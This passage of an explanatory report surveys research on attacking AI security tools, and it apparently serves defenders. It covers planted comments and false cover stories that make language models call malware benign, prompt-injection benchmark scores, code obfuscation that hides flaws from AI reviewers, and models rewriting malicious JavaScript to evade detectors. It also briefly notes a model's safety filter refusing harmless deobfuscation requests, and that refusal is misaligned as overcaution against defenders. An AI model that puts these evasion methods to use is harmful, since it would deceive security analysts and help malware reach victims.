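Talos counted runs, so its 35% success rate could mean that the text always worked on 35% of files and never on the others. In that case, an attacker would gain nothing by resubmitting a file that had failed. The rate could also mean that the text worked on every file about 35% of the time. An attacker could then resubmit the same file until it passed, with a 73% chance of success within three independent attempts. The 35% also describes the best techniques, so an attacker who copied a comment without testing it should expect a lower rate.

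Talos's 35% is higher than the figure for a typical model in Cloudflare's table, but the two experiments measured different things. Cloudflare reported the change in detection across all its scripts, including those a model had originally missed. Its most vulnerable model lost 23 of the 90 scripts it had originally caught, or about 26%, which isn't far from Talos's figure. This calculation assumes that the comments didn't also help the model detect any new scripts.

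### A cover story instead of an order

Choi and colleagues obtained much larger effects in September 2026 with ALIBI, an attack that adds a small amount of text that the program never uses. The text contains a false but coherent account of what the file is, which makes its suspicious features seem normal, and it gives the model no instructions. The program behaves as before, and the model can still see all the original evidence of malice.

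The researchers took 50 malicious Windows programs from MalwareBazaar, a public collection of malware. Ordinary software extracted each file's readable strings, imported functions and other properties. A model then gave a verdict of malicious, suspicious, unknown or benign, with a confidence score and its reasoning. The model classified each file once. The researchers chose the attack in advance and did not adjust it based on the model's replies.

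Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 35 of the original 50 programs as malicious, and Choi and colleagues used those 35 to compare three models. The counts below are calculated from their reported success rates and average downgrades.

| Model | Benign | Unknown | Suspicious | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 3 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

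Gemini accepted the cover story for 30 of the 35 programs, usually with high confidence. When the researchers instead planted direct orders in the same files, Gemini classified none of them as benign. The order in the Skynet malware also failed when Check Point Research tested it on other models.

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never classified an altered program as benign. GPT rated 25 of the 35 altered programs (71.4%) below malicious, and Claude rated 15 (42.9%) below malicious. When the verdict stayed malicious, stated confidence fell by an average of 0.074 for GPT and 0.019 for Claude, on a scale from 0 to 1. The downgraded files might wait longer for an analyst, but they would still carry a warning.

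The 71.4% and 42.9% figures are upper limits on the cover story's effect, because Choi and colleagues selected the 35 programs by Gemini's original verdicts, and GPT or Claude might already have considered some of them merely suspicious. The study's confidence score comparison includes nine programs that GPT rated suspicious both with and without the cover story, although some of those may come from outside the 35. Gemini's result doesn't have this problem, since Gemini had originally called all 35 malicious. But Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025 and is older than the other two models, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the three companies' current models would rank.

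The attack worked less well on 40 malicious Linux programs. Gemini changed 16 verdicts from malicious to benign, while GPT downgraded one program and Claude three. Choi and colleagues explain that many of the Linux files resembled malware for routers and other small devices, which fit the cover story less well. How well the story fits the evidence therefore seems to matter, and a story that contradicts the file can make a model more suspicious. In small pilot tests, models took such contradictions as a sign that the file was masquerading as something else.

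Windows Defender, an older scanner, was only a partial backup. It detected 39 of the 50 original Windows programs but missed 10 of those 39 after the added text and altered file properties changed the patterns it matches.

The researchers then tried a defensive prompt, which warned the model that an attacker could control the file's strings and properties and that it needed to verify any claims the file contained about itself. The prompt did not mention cover stories, so it was not tailored to their attack. They ran Gemini on the 35 programs with and without the warning at the same time. With the warning, Gemini called 15 programs benign (42.9%), down from 29 (82.9%), and gave 22 programs any verdict below malicious, down from 31.

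The improvement is clearly real, because the AI analyst judged 14 programs benign without the warning but not with it, and none the other way round. The run without the warning differed from the main experiment by only one program, so chance variation between runs was small. However, the researchers tested no harmless files, so they could not tell whether the more sceptical prompt would cause false alarms.

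The model also could not fully carry out the verification that the warning called for. A genuine Windows program often has a digital signature, which software can check to confirm who published it, but the system in this experiment did not give the model the result of such a check. The model had been instructed to doubt the file's description of itself, but could compare that description only with the file's other contents.

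### Obeying planted text and believing it

In this section, a model obeys planted text when it treats the text as an instruction, and believes it when it accepts a claim in the text as fact. Either can lead to a verdict of "benign". A model that obeys an order to report a file as safe has abandoned the analyst's task, while one that believes a cover story still does the task but reaches the wrong answer from false evidence.

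A customs officer faces a similar pair of problems. The officer can easily reject a note in a suitcase with instructions to let it through, because the contents of a suitcase have no authority over the inspection. Forged import papers are harder to reject, because reading papers is part of the job, most papers are genuine, and the officer has to check them against something other than the suitcase.

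A model can often reject an instruction planted in a file without determining whether the file is malicious. It only has to identify the text as an instruction that came from the file, and developers can train it to ignore such instructions. This training may be imperfect, as the experiments on role confusion showed, but it targets a recognisable kind of text. A false product description is harder to target because it need not contain an instruction, and honest programs contain product descriptions too.

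A model also can't solve the problem by ignoring everything the attacker wrote, because that includes the evidence of the program's purpose. To resist a false account, the model has to weigh each piece of evidence, compare it with the rest, and leave a claim unconfirmed when nothing independent supports it.

In Choi and colleagues' experiment, when Claude kept the malicious verdict, it often questioned the planted story in its explanation. It pointed out that real products rarely include comments that justify their behaviour to people examining the code, and it compared the program's imported functions with those it would expect in the claimed product. This scepticism limited the effect of the planted text, but Claude still downgraded many files from malicious to suspicious.

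Gemini 2.5 Pro's results are the clearest evidence that resisting crude orders does not protect a model from false claims. Reading the same files, it rejected every order but accepted most of the stories. Because the orders were crude, their failure in all 35 attempts doesn't show that the model would resist a carefully designed injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on an earlier benchmark of strong injections, attacks on models such as the later Gemini 3 Pro succeeded as much as 92% of the time.

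Real planted text often combines both, as in Cloudflare's notices and the comment in FRUITSHELL. The forged error messages in macOS.Gaslight depend mostly on the AI analyst accepting them as real.

### Prompt injection scores for current models

Most general benchmarks for prompt injection measure whether a model obeys the injected instructions. The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public set of 17 safety benchmarks on 1 December, one of which measures how AI systems respond to malicious instructions in outside content.

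Gemini 4 Argon had the best result on this benchmark (2.3%) and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the worst (94.3%). iAfrica reports 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, these figures are the probability of a compromise across 15 different attacks. If the attacks were independent and equally strong, the earlier formula for repeated jailbreak attempts would imply a success rate per attack of about 0.16% for Gemini 4 Argon, 6.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 17% for Nemotron. Real attacks differ in strength, so these conversions are rough, but they show how much repeated attempts can contribute to a score of 94.3%.

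The same formula is inaccurate for much larger numbers of attempts. On the earlier benchmark, a single strong injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the actual rates were 33.6% and 63%. As with jailbreaks, some cases were much harder than others. Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% would probably rise if an attacker had 100 attempts, but the 2.3% alone isn't enough to calculate by how much.

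Set beside the malware experiments, Gray Swan's scores differ in both the kind of text and the definition of success:

| Test | What the planted text does | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 20 comments | Claims that a script is safe | Malicious scripts detected, average of seven models | 68.0% before, 67.4% after |
| Fetterman, best techniques | Tries to influence automated analysis | Runs that went the attacker's way | About 35% |
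| Choi and colleagues, direct orders | Tells the model what to answer | Malicious verdicts changed to benign, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 35 |
| Choi and colleagues, cover story | Gives a false account of the file | Malicious verdicts changed to benign, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 |
| iAfrica, on Gray Swan's benchmark | Gives a malicious instruction | Compromise within 15 attacks | 2.3% to 94.3% |

A low Gray Swan score is useful to a security team that gives an agent tools, because the agent is less likely to carry out a planted order, such as releasing a file from quarantine. It is much weaker evidence about whether the agent will call a file benign after reading a false description of it. A high score is more informative, because a model that often follows commands in untrusted content is a poor choice for reading malware, even if it is good at spotting false claims.

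There are good reasons to take the scores seriously. Gray Swan keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that developers can't train their models on them, and takes attacks from public contests in which people adapt to the models' replies. In a contest that ended on 27 November 2026, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models. Attempts succeeded 11.4% of the time against Nemotron, again the easiest to break, and 0.3% of the time against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest. Gray Swan does paid work for AI developers, but says that it funds its public tests itself and controls what it publishes. Nvidia was its partner on 12 of the benchmarks, yet Nvidia's own model came last for prompt injection.

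According to iAfrica, Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, warns that attackers increasingly use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. Such passages would look out of place in most emails, but less so in the code that a malware-analysis model processes.

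## Does obfuscated code defeat a model that looks for flaws or malware?

An attacker can mislead a model by obfuscating the program's code, without giving the model any instructions or false claims. Malware authors could do this, and so could a dishonest contributor to a software project who wants to hide a security flaw from a model that reviews the code.

Whether obfuscation defeats a model depends heavily on how the code is rewritten. In a study of 15 older models, the most drastic technique hid about 80% of the flaws that the models had previously found in C and C++ code, but milder changes exposed almost as many flaws as they hid. A current coding agent handled several textbook obfuscation techniques well but often failed after the code was tidied in ways that programmers ordinarily use. Models can undo some kinds of obfuscation, especially when other software does the exact calculations.

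### Three ways to rewrite a program

An obfuscating transformation *T* turns a program *P* into a new program *P′*:

P′ = T(P)

The two programs must behave the same for anyone who runs them, although *P′* may be longer or slower. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides these transformations into layout, data-flow and control-flow obfuscation.

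This Python function adds a delivery charge of 5 to orders below 50:

```python
def order_total(price, quantity):
    total = price * quantity
    if total < 50:
        total = total + 5  # delivery charge
    return total
```

Layout obfuscation changes names, comments, spacing and the choice between equivalent constructions, such as two kinds of loop. Here is the function with new names and no comment:

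```python
def f1(a, b):
    c = a * b
    if c < 50:
        c = c + 5
    return c
```

A reader can still follow the arithmetic but can no longer tell that it concerns an order. Models learn in training that names and comments usually describe the code around them, so they rely on them as clues. In a security review, a name like `isAdmin` suggests that a line controls access and that a missing check there would matter. (Misleading comments, discussed earlier, go further by replacing a true clue with a false one.)

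Control-flow obfuscation changes how the program moves from one step to the next. In control-flow flattening, each step becomes a separate block inside a loop, and a variable determines which block runs next:

```python
def f1(a, b):
    s = 0
    while s != 2:
        if s == 0:
            c = a * b
            s = 1 if c < 50 else 2
        else:
            c = c + 5
            s = 2
    return c
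```

For three items at 10 each, all three versions return 35. In the flattened version, `s` starts at 0, becomes 1 because 30 is below 50, and becomes 2 after the program adds the charge, which ends the loop. A model reading this version has to track `s` to discover that the charge depends on the total, which the original layout showed at a glance.

Data-flow obfuscation disguises the values a program uses and how it stores them. It could replace 50 with `7 * 8 - 6`, break a web address into fragments or pack several variables into one list. This deprives the model of recognisable constants and strings, which often reveal what a program connects to or how much memory it is meant to use.

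Virtualisation, the most drastic control-flow technique, translates the program into invented instructions, often just numbers, and adds a small interpreter to run them. Most of the readable code then belongs to the interpreter, which looks much the same whatever the program does. Mixed-language obfuscation moves part of a program into another language, either by embedding assembly language (a readable form of the processor's instructions) or by calling a separate library. Li and colleagues classify it as layout obfuscation, although it changes much more than the program's appearance.

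### How Li and colleagues tested 15 models

The researchers collected 565 files with known flaws: 143 in C, 84 in C++, 210 in Python and 128 in Solidity, a language for programs that run on a blockchain. They covered 19 obfuscation techniques, combining some related ones to make 12 altered versions of each file. Fifteen models from the DeepSeek, OpenAI, Qwen and Llama families then looked for flaws in the original and altered files. The altered files alone required more than 100,000 tests.

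Each report received a score from 1 to 4:

| Score | What the model reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No flaws | Failure |
| 2 | One or more flaws, but not the known one | Failure |
| 3 | Only the known flaw | Success |
| 4 | The known flaw and others | Success |

A downgrade means that the model succeeded on the original file but failed on the altered one, and an upgrade means the reverse. The scale does not penalise false alarms, so a model that lists ten flaws succeeds if one of them is right. Every file contained a flaw, so the experiment could not show how often obfuscation makes a model flag sound code.

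Llama 3.3 70B assigned the scores, although it was also one of the 15 models being tested. The researchers checked its scoring on 100 cases.

### Why an 80% success rate hardly changes the total

Virtualisation had the largest effect, with an attack success rate of about 80% on C and C++, followed by mixed-language code at about 75%. But Li and colleagues found that obfuscation left the overall numbers of successful and failed detections largely unchanged.

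Both results can be true because they measure different things. The study does not state what the 80% is a share of, but it must be the flaws that a model had originally found, since no model found more than 29% of the flaws in the original C or C++ files. If a model finds 20 of 100 flaws and virtualisation hides 16 of those 20, the attack succeeds 80% of the time, but the model's detection rate falls by only 16 percentage points, from 20% to 4%.

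Virtualisation was also just one of 12 versions, and most of the others lowered detection rates much less, as the figures for five of the models on C code show. The averages are calculated from the study's rates for the individual versions.

| Model | Original code | Average of all 12 versions | Virtualised code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29% | 24% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 17% | 1% |
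| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 11% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 8% | 13% | 4% |

Virtualisation reduced DeepSeek-V3's detection rate from 17% to 1%. The model's average over all 12 versions was still 17%, because it did better on several of the milder versions than on the original code.

Mixed-language code had uneven effects. Embedded assembly lowered DeepSeek-R1's detection rate on C only from 29% to 28%, but calls to another language lowered it to 16%. In one passage, Li and colleagues cite such calls as an example of a weaker technique, which doesn't fit their figures.

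Over the whole study, downgrades made up 7.5% (Python) to 10.7% (Solidity) of tests, and upgrades made up 6.4% (C++) to 8.1% (Solidity). These are percentages of all tests, including those on flaws that the models found in neither version, so they can't be compared with the 80%. Downgrades exceeded upgrades by less than three percentage points in every language.

The total can therefore stay stable while many individual answers change. A study of hardware designs, *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), found the same thing in a different task. Renaming raised one model's overall accuracy by 9.8 points, even though the model got 19.5% of its previously correct answers wrong. Adding redundant parentheses, which don't change the design, made two models get 21.8% and 27.0% of their previously correct answers wrong.

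The average also matters little to an attacker with one flaw to hide, because they may be able to try several ways of obfuscating it and keep one that works.

### Why some flaws became easier to find

Li and colleagues suggest that obfuscation sometimes removes misleading clues. If a function's name implies that its input has already been checked, a model may not verify this, whereas a meaningless name forces it to look at the code. The same types of flaw, including memory errors and faulty access control, were common among both downgrades and upgrades, which fits the idea that these flaws depend on small details that obfuscation can hide or expose.

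Part of the improvement may be luck, because models often reported more flaws of any kind when the code looked strange. A model that names more possible flaws will name the right one more often by chance, and its wrong guesses don't count against it. Qwen2.5 32B reported at least one flaw in 32% of the original C++ files, but in more than half of the files under nearly every obfuscation technique. Its success rate also rose, from 12% to between 13% and 20%.

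The researchers also tried a looser test, in which any reported flaw counted as a success. Detection rates rose by roughly 40 percentage points on average, and obfuscation rarely lowered them. DeepSeek-V3 reported a flaw in 70% of the original C++ files and in all of the virtualised ones. Li and colleagues conclude that models can often confirm that a flaw exists even after heavy obfuscation. But the test included no files without flaws, so it can't show whether the models detected real flaws or would report flaws in any code. Such warnings also give a reviewer little help, because every obfuscated file gets one and the reviewer still has to find the real flaw.

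### Model size, reasoning and coding agents

Li and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which models resist obfuscation best. They rank DeepSeek as the least stable family and Qwen as the most stable, but then describe Qwen as particularly susceptible. The ranking may partly reflect how many flaws each family found before obfuscation, since obfuscation can only hide flaws that a model would otherwise find. The two DeepSeek models originally found 78% and 83% of the Solidity flaws, compared with 29% to 62% for the six Qwen-based models.

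They also conclude that proprietary models tend to be steadier than open ones. The results on C code don't support this. GPT-4o's average detection rate fell from 16% to 9%, while the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 stayed at 17%.

The evidence on model size is limited. The study reports that models with fewer than 8 billion parameters are much easier to mislead, and that increasing size beyond that helps little. But only two of the models with a known size are that small, and both are 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues say nearly the opposite, that the larger models were more likely to suffer downgrades.

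They similarly claim that reasoning models did better on the original code but that their performance fell more under obfuscation, especially in the Qwen and Llama families. The detection rates on the original code contradict the first part of this claim. In 20 comparisons between a Qwen or Llama model and a reasoning version of the same size, the reasoning version did better in only seven. These reasoning versions were small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, so they are a poor guide to current reasoning models.

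*Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026), which summarises several other studies, reports that models perform worse as obfuscation becomes more complex, and that general-purpose models can hold up better than models specialised in code.

Li and colleagues also tested two coding agents, GitHub Copilot with GPT-5 and Codex with GPT-5-Codex. For each language, they chose the five files where obfuscation had caused the most downgrades and the five where it had caused the most upgrades. The agents usually found more flaws than the plain models, both before and after obfuscation. The agents had the most trouble with embedded assembly in Solidity and virtualisation in C and C++. Codex originally found the flaw in all five of the Solidity files with the most downgrades, but in only two of them after the researchers added assembly.

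Each group had five files, so one changed answer moves a rate by 20 percentage points. For example, DeepSeek-V3 did worse inside Copilot than on its own on four kinds of altered Python code, and a single file accounted for all four differences.

The choice of files also favoured the agents. The downgrade-prone files were those on which obfuscation had hurt the 15 plain models most, and the agents' results were not used to select them. An agent with the same average robustness as the plain models would therefore probably look better on those files. This makes it hard to choose between the study's two conclusions, that agents are substantially more robust than plain models and that obfuscation affects both almost equally.

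### Did the rewritten programs still contain the flaw?

All these results depend on the altered program keeping the flaw. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write the altered versions, with instructions to preserve what the code did. They then checked all of the almost 6,800 files by hand and corrected the errors they found. The C files averaged 256 lines before rewriting. They do not report running tests on the altered programs or triggering the flaws in them.

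GPT-4o's mistakes would be easy to miss. If it left out the faulty line while restructuring a function, a model that reported no flaw would be right, but the study would record a downgrade. Li and colleagues found that detection was more likely to fail when obfuscation made the code shorter or simpler. They attribute this to the loss of useful context, but missing code would produce the same pattern. The risk is greatest with virtualisation, where GPT-4o must translate the program into a new instruction set, so the 80% may be too high.

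*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) makes a related criticism of attacks on code-reviewing models. Some of these attacks edit the program in ways that stop it from compiling, and a program that doesn't compile can't contain a working flaw.

Another weakness is that the 15 models found only 7% to 29% of the flaws in the original C files. GPT-4o's 16% is about 23 of 143 files, and its fall to 3% on virtualised code is a net loss of about 19. People may not do much better. *Large Language Models in Security Code Review and Testing* (Beljulji and Gür, 2025) cites an experiment in which software developers found about a third of the known flaws on average, though in different code. Most of the 15 models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are also well out of date.

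### Current agents and ordinary code changes

*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test on newer models. An agent received a program's source code and had to produce an input that crashed the flawed version but not the repaired one. After every rewrite of the code, the researchers rebuilt the program, ran its own tests and confirmed that an input known to crash it still did, so they could be much more confident that the flaw was still there.

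They compared six standard obfuscations with 21 kinds of change that programmers make in ordinary work, such as moving repeated lines into a shared function. They had identified these changes in 2,047 real edits to C and C++ projects. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, had the following success rates:

| Version of the code | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 63.3% |
| New formatting | 66.7% |
| "If-else" statements replaced with "switch" | 65.0% |
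| No comments | 58.3% |
| Added code that never runs | 53.3% |
| Loops replaced with recursion | 31.6% |
| New names | 23.3% |
| Average of the 21 ordinary changes | 36.8% |

Renaming was the most effective technique here, but Li and colleagues considered it one of the weaker ones. The replacement names may explain some of the difference. Li and colleagues used meaningless codes, while Zhu and colleagues mention confusing names, which can mislead a model.

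An agent can undo much of standard obfuscation if it knows which technique was used. When the researchers told the agent the technique and let it rewrite the code before looking for the flaw, its success rate on the obfuscated programs rose by an average of 25.9 points. The same help added only 3.5 points on programs with the ordinary changes. An agent can easily replace meaningless names, but it has nothing to repair in a program sensibly divided into functions.

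For example, between two versions of the networking library Mongoose, its developers placed two function calls in separate files without changing what the program did. The agent found the flaw in the earlier version. In the later one, it failed to connect the two calls, followed false leads and used up its budget.

However, running out of budget caused only a minority of failures. In 80% of the failed attempts that the researchers examined, the agent stopped before its budget ran out and submitted an input that triggered no flaw. With four times the budget, its success rate on the altered programs was still about 20 percentage points below its rate on the originals. Combining three ordinary changes reduced the success rate to 20.0%.

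Across six combinations of model and agent software, the average success rate fell from 32.8% to 20.4%. Some changes helped, including one that raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 16.7% to 26.7%, so improvements are not limited to the older models or to Li and colleagues' scoring method.

Judging by the percentages, Zhu and colleagues appear to have used about 20 tasks and run each one three times, which is too few to rank the individual changes with confidence. They also chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could already solve, which could make any rewrite of the code look harmful, because a lucky success on the original code would often fail to repeat. But reformatting the code did not lower the success rate at all, so luck is unlikely to explain a fall of more than 26 points.

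Zhu and colleagues present these changes as a defence, since a software owner could publish code in a form that slows down attackers' agents. The owner could scan the clearer version first. The same result means that when a model reviews code, a clean report on one version is weak evidence about the next, even if nobody has tried to hide anything.

### Models that undo obfuscation

A model can also help by rewriting a disguised program in readable form for other tools or people to examine. In *JsDeObsBench*, Chen, Jin and Lin (2025) tested this ability on 36,260 obfuscated JavaScript programs made from 1,298 solutions to programming exercises. The exercises came with test cases, so the researchers could run each model's output and check that it still gave the right answers.

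GPT-4o's deobfuscated code worked in 93.4% of cases, compared with about 84% for Codestral, an open-weight model, and for each of two conventional deobfuscation tools. The other four models had rates between 30% and 64%.

A tool that changed nothing would also pass the tests, so Chen and colleagues measured clarity separately, by how much shorter each program became when they counted its operations and values. GPT-4o reduced this length by 38%, and the conventional tools by 22% and 2%. The conventional tools were far faster, taking less than a third of a second per program. GPT-4o also failed on some programs whose only disguise was the removal of spacing and comments, because its safety filter blocked the request, which is another case of safeguards hindering defenders.

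Google combines a model with conventional software. Jiang, Kovuri and colleagues (2025), in *CASCADE*, describe a system that the company uses to detect malicious JavaScript. It targets Obfuscator.IO, which they identify as the obfuscator most used by malware developers. Obfuscator.IO moves a program's readable strings into a scrambled table and adds functions that retrieve them. The system recovers the strings in three steps:

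1. Gemini identifies the functions that store, reorder and retrieve the strings.
2. A JavaScript engine runs those functions in isolation to obtain the original strings.
3. A compiler tool puts each string back where the program uses it.

When Gemini returned an answer, it identified the functions correctly 99.56% of the time. The later steps succeeded on 98.93% of 11,736 test programs and recovered an average of 945 strings in 2.3 seconds. "Success" means that the software finished within a minute without crashing, so the figure does not show that every string was correct. The researchers obfuscated the test programs themselves, using one tool's standard settings. The system does not yet reverse techniques such as control-flow flattening.

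Jiang and colleagues do not let the model do the calculations because a single arithmetic error can reverse the meaning of a program. They once asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to deobfuscate a program that printed "world hello". The model worked out the correct output in its reasoning but answered with the more familiar "hello world".

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026) tested models that had to do such calculations themselves. They hid an IP address, the numerical address of a computer on a network, in each of 336 harmless JavaScript programs. Analysts look for these addresses in malware because they can reveal the attacker's servers. Four of the five models found every address after simple encoding, renaming, the addition of unused code and more complex structural changes.

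When the researchers encrypted the addresses, all five models found almost none of them. The file contained the encryption key and the decryption routine, which was all the information the models needed, but they could not carry out the steps reliably. The models made up some answers, including one false address that appeared 206 times across the experiment.

Morales and colleagues asked models from about 2024 for a direct answer and did not let them run code. A current agent could run the decryption routine in isolation, much as Google's system runs the functions that retrieve strings. The experiment is therefore better evidence for giving models suitable tools than for a lasting limit on what they can recover. Virtualised code probably causes trouble for a similar reason, because a reader has to follow its invented instructions exactly to learn what the program does.

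### Compiled programs and malware

Much malware reaches analysts as a compiled program, which is harder to read than JavaScript even without obfuscation. Compilation usually discards comments and most names, so a decompiler can't restore them. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested nine models on decompiled C and C++ programs and found that reasoning ability mattered more than size. At the heaviest level of obfuscation, DeepSeek-R1's output scored 62.89% for similarity in meaning to the original code, compared with 58.30% for a model trained to deobfuscate code. These scores don't measure how many of the programs still worked.

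The advantage for reasoning seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' results. But rebuilding a program step by step gives a model more opportunity to reason than naming a flaw does, and DeepSeek-R1 is far larger than the reasoning versions that Li and colleagues found most fragile.

The binary study also included malicious programs. Reasoning models reduced the complexity of these programs by nearly 60%, while the specially trained model preserved their meaning best. Chen and colleagues included 4,515 obfuscated samples of JavaScript malware and found that models were especially good at simplifying them. Both studies used older models and scored the rewritten code. Neither measured how often obfuscation changes a current model's verdict on real malware, which a triage team would most want to know.

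*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, reports that an attacker's misleading names can survive when the model rewrites obfuscated code into a readable version. An analyst who sees only that version may assume that the model chose a function's name based on what the function does, when the attacker supplied it.

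## Can language models disguise code themselves?

Language models can disguise known malware well enough to get it past detectors that classify programs by how their code looks. They are less reliable than conventional obfuscators, because a model can change what a program does as well as how it looks. Attackers already use models to write decoy code and quickly produce new versions of malware. Malware that uses a model to rewrite itself after reaching a victim is much rarer, and the best-documented example was an unfinished experiment.

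### What a model adds to an older obfuscator

A conventional obfuscator applies fixed rules. Once its developers have tested a rule, the tool can apply it to any number of programs with little risk of breaking them. But fixed rules also leave recognisable patterns. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes in its December 2024 study *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t* that defenders can easily fingerprint the popular tools. Google's deobfuscation system for JavaScript, described in the previous section, uses such patterns to find the functions that hide a program's strings.

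When a language model rewrites a script to disguise it, the result looks like ordinary code, with plausible names and a normal structure, and usually differs each time. Unit 42 measured the entropy of disguised scripts, which is roughly how random their characters look. Scripts rewritten by a model were much closer in entropy to the originals than scripts produced by the obfuscation tool Obfuscator.IO. A detector that treats random-looking code as suspicious is therefore less likely to flag the model's versions.

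A model may break the program it is disguising. A student thesis, *On Obfuscating JavaScript Code Using Large Language Models*, found that a model could disguise simple programs, but that some of its versions contained errors, behaved differently from the original or hardly changed the code. Errors also accumulate over repeated rewrites. If each rewrite preserves the program's behaviour 95% of the time, five in a row will all preserve it only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). An attacker who can test each version can discard the broken ones, so errors slow the attack but don't prevent it.

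### Appearance and behaviour

Rewriting malware defeats a signature by removing the bytes that the signature matches. A machine-learning detector can tolerate small changes, but if it has learned to associate malware with certain names, strings or formatting, enough rewriting can remove those too.

Behaviour is harder to change, because the attacker needs the program to keep doing its job. A phishing page has to collect a password and send it somewhere, whatever its script looks like. Suppose that a detector's verdict *d* depends only on what a program *P* does, written B(P). If the disguised version *P′* behaves the same way, the verdict stays the same:

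B(P′) = B(P), so d(P′) = d(P)

Real detectors fall short of this. They monitor a program for a limited time, and some malware stays inactive when it detects that it is running on an analyst's machine. A password stealer can also get the same password through different operating-system functions. But to exploit these gaps, an attacker has to change what the program does as well as how its code is written.

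### Fragments of assembly code

In *Can LLMs Obfuscate Code?*, Mohseni, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) asked whether a language model could replace the rewriting engine in metamorphic malware, which changes its own code as it spreads. Such an engine is difficult to write and makes the malware larger. Malware that sent its code to a commercial model for rewriting could be smaller, and its traffic would look innocent because it would go to a well-known company's address.

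The researchers took pieces of assembly code, about 20 instructions each, mostly from Windows 7 and 8.1 software. They used ordinary scripts to disguise each piece with three standard techniques, which produced 109,400 pairs of original and disguised code for each technique. They then told eight models to apply the same techniques, with up to 15 worked examples, and trained a ninth, smaller model on the pairs.

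They did not prove that the models' output still worked, because they considered such proofs impossible at this scale. Instead, they measured how much the entropy of the text changed:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here *p(c)* is the share of characters in the text that are *c*. Mohseni and colleagues considered a change of 10% to 20% ideal. A smaller change suggested that the model had done little, and a larger one suggested that it might have altered what the code did. They also wanted a score above 0.9 on a standard measure of similarity between the two texts.

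Neither measure can show that code works, because changing one digit in an instruction could break a program and leave both scores almost the same. The specially trained model reached similarity scores of 0.96 to 0.99, but only because it mostly copied the code without disguising it.

GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeekCoder-v2 did best overall. When GPT-4o-mini inserted useless instructions, entropy changed by 17.5% to 26.9%. When it rearranged the order of execution with the help of examples, entropy changed by 43% to 49%, far above the range the researchers considered safe. They still counted this as its strongest technique and attributed the high figure to the extra jump instructions it requires. But they had set the range after human experts judged GPT-4o-mini's output the closest to a person's work, so the range is not an independent test of that model.

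Three malware specialists ranked the output of eight models on 200 samples. GPT-4o-mini came first for one technique and DeepSeekCoder-v2 for the other two, which doesn't fit the study's conclusion that the GPT family was dominant. Some of the average ranks are also above 8, although the scale was 1 to 8.

The researchers did not test any detectors. They had also removed calls and many jumps from the original code, which made the pieces simpler than a real program. The study is therefore evidence that models from 2024 could write plausible disguised fragments, but much weaker evidence that they could rewrite a whole piece of malware so that it would run and avoid detection.

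### Malicious JavaScript against a real detector

Unit 42 tested complete malicious scripts against its own deep-learning detector. It started with a few hundred JavaScript samples and a list of ways a model could rewrite them. At each step, its software tried every remaining kind of rewrite, discarded any version that behaved differently and kept the one the detector rated least suspicious. With five kinds of rewrite, this takes at most 15 model calls per script (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1), few enough to repeat the search on thousands of scripts.

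Unit 42 checked behaviour with a tool that simulates several possible paths through a script and lists the script's actions, such as redirecting the browser or contacting a server. This provides much stronger evidence than a similarity score, but a simulation can miss behaviour that depends on unusual conditions.

The detector's verdict changed from malicious to benign for 88% of the samples. For one script, from a page that stole passwords, the detector's score fell from almost 100% to less than 1%. Thirteen security products on VirusTotal had flagged the original script, but none flagged the rewritten one, even four days later.

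The 88% figure comes from a test in which the software received the detector's exact score after every change. Most criminals lack this advantage and get only a verdict from a commercial product, or nothing. The VirusTotal result suggests that a disguise made for one detector can work on others, but Unit 42 gives detailed figures for only one script.

Unit 42 also didn't run the same search with a conventional obfuscator. All the rewrites in its detailed example were simple enough for older tools to make, so a model may not have been necessary. The entropy comparison suggests the model's versions would be harder to detect, but it doesn't measure how many more of them would have escaped detection.

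The company then used the method for defence, generating 10,000 rewritten versions of phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier and adding them to the detector's training data. Retraining raised the detection rate on real scripts from 2022 and later by 10%. Unit 42 doesn't report how many harmless scripts the new detector flagged, or whether the same search could defeat it.

### Flaws hidden in another model's training data

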